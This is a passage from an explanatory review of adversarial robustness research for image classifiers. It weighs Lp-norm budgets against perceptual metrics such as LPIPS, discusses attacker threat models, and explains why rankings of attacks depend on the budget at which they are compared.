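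### Software and past results

Testing a classifier under an Lp norm takes a few lines of code. RobustBench's software loads a robust classifier by name, and running AutoAttack on it then requires little more than the norm and the perturbation budget. Foolbox, CleverHans, AdverTorch and several other libraries supply ready-made attacks. Adapting these tools to LPIPS would take more than changing one setting, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks directly minimises the Lp norm of the perturbation, and the two based on PGD would need a way to bring the image back within an LPIPS budget.

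A researcher who chose LPIPS would also lose most of the published results to compare against. The package page alone lists 75 robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. No paper discussed here gives convenience as its reason for using Lp norms, so this explanation is an inference from practice. The RobustBench team came close to giving that reason on its 2020 website, where it wrote that it began with Lp norms because they are the most studied area. That reasoning is partly circular, since a leaderboard for Lp norms gives people a reason to keep studying them.

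Software is a temporary obstacle to using perceptual metrics. The attack from Rony and colleagues, for example, already switches easily from L2 to LPIPS. Past results are a more lasting obstacle, because researchers would have to test the old classifiers again with those metrics.

Researchers study Lp robustness partly for reasons unrelated to human vision. Croce and colleagues list uses such as adapting a trained network to a new task, making its decisions easier to interpret, and stabilising the training of image generators. L-infinity is a poor model of the eye, but that may hardly matter for these uses.

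### Is Lp robustness a necessary first step?

Carlini and colleagues make the best-known argument for continuing with Lp norms. They accept that these budgets are very limited and don't match real threats perfectly, but argue that a classifier that fails against small Lp perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, so solving the limited problem is a useful exercise. Serban and colleagues similarly find it hard to believe that other measures will produce more robust classifiers when nobody has solved robustness even for Lp norms.

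The first version is sound whenever a realistic attacker can make every change that the Lp budget allows. Suppose an attacker may use any image that looks the same as the original. Few viewers notice changes of 4/255, so this attacker can use nearly all of those perturbations, as well as others such as small shifts and changes of colour. A classifier that fails on the Lp perturbations will therefore almost always fail against this attacker too.

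The condition doesn't always hold. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't adjust single pixels in the camera's image, so a classifier might fail at 4/255 and still resist everything this attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues note that most research assumes, often without saying so, that the attacker controls the pixels directly. The condition also fails for some perceptual metrics, which assign large distances to faint perturbations and would exclude them from the budget.

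The second version is weaker because it moves from testing to training, and results from Laidlaw and colleagues count against it. Their LPIPS training with AlexNet's features matched L2 training against L2 attacks and did about twice as well against five kinds of attack together. In that experiment, changing the measure produced a more robust classifier even though the Lp problem remained unsolved.

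Lp robustness clearly does not carry over reliably to other changes. In the same experiments, L-infinity training gave very little protection against shifted pixels. Sharif and colleagues point to earlier work in which the best Lp defences of the time failed against small rotations and shifts. Croce and colleagues give an example with no attacker, in which they tested an ordinary classifier and three from the L-infinity leaderboard on 1,000 small photographs with heavy artificial fog.

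| Classifier | Accuracy under L-infinity attack, 8/255 | Accuracy in heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 74.4% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, 2019 | 49.3% | 38.8% |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | 53.4% | 22.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 59.5% | 31.1% |

Fog is an unfavourable case. Averaged over all the corruptions in that collection, adversarial training helps, according to Croce and colleagues.

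None of this refutes the argument by Carlini and colleagues that robustness under Lp norms does not imply robustness to other changes. Failure at 4/255 is a problem for almost any use in which an attacker controls the pixels, but success is little evidence of robustness to shifts, colour changes or fog. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small Lp perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

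Lp attacks can also help find rare failures, even if no realistic attacker would use them. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search for failures may find it. For that purpose, a clearly defined set of inputs matters more than a model of human sight.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

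Pixel distances and perceptual metrics are both based on the assumption that an attacker must stay close to an original. Gilmer and colleagues question that assumption and sort attackers by what their images, sounds or files must achieve.

| What the attacker needs | Example | Role for a distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| A change nobody can detect | No compelling real case found | Central |
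| The same content | A pirated boxing match | Small, since viewers accept obvious changes |
| An input that seems genuine | An advertisement that secretly commands a voice assistant | None, unless the attacker started from a real one |
| A certain kind of content | Malware that still runs | None |
| Nothing in particular | Any input that causes the error | None |

Pirates already crop videos or film a television screen, and they don't care whether the result has a high SSIM. Someone trying to get a compromising picture of another person past a social network's filter needs the victim to be recognisable, but the picture can look obviously edited. Serban and colleagues add that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign could simply cover or remove the sign.

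This argument weakens the security case for perceptual metrics as much as the case for Lp norms, so a researcher who accepts it has little reason to replace an L-infinity budget with an LPIPS budget. It would be better to describe a particular attacker and test the changes that attacker could make, such as the pirate's cropping.

Liu and colleagues defend the interest in hidden perturbations by arguing that a conspicuous attack risks early detection, for example when drivers report a strange patch on a traffic sign. That is a fair point about suspicion, but the drivers see only the altered sign, so a full-reference metric doesn't measure what they judge. Gilmer and colleagues criticize only work that claims to improve security, so their criticism doesn't apply to other reasons for studying small perturbations.

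### Would a new metric make comparisons consistent?

Two papers can compare the same attacks correctly and still disagree about which is stronger. In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Wu, Zhou and colleagues studied why. They mention PASS as a response to the poor match between Lp norms and human perception, but argue that changing one or two metrics can't remove the disagreements.

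One cause is that most papers compare attacks at a single budget. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues plotted the success rates of two iterative versions of FGSM, one with momentum and one without, against L2 distance. The curves cross near a success rate of 100%. The momentum attack is better before the crossing and worse after it, so the attacks' ranking depends on where they are compared. Another cause is the choice of settings, because an attack's best settings can differ from one distance to another.

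Wu and colleagues make their point about metrics without testing PASS, but there are good reasons to believe it. Replacing L2 with peak signal-to-noise ratio only relabels the horizontal axis for images of the same size, so every crossing remains. A metric that ranks the images differently could remove or create a crossing. Crossings also occur with PASS, as they did in the attacks on facial attributes.

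They compare whole curves. They divide a range of distances into equal parts, take each attack's best result in each part, join these results into a curve and measure the area under it. The comparison no longer depends on the choice of a single budget, but the winner can still depend on the range, so they ask researchers to state which range they used.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* shows that attacks can rank differently on the same metrics depending on how they are compared. At a fixed budget of 16/255, attacks that fool more classifiers tend to produce worse-looking images. When each attack instead uses only the budget it needs to reach a given success rate, the stronger attacks score better on almost all of the paper's quality measures. To succeed about half the time, for example, the momentum version of FGSM needed 22/255, while a stronger recent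 attack needed only 6/255.
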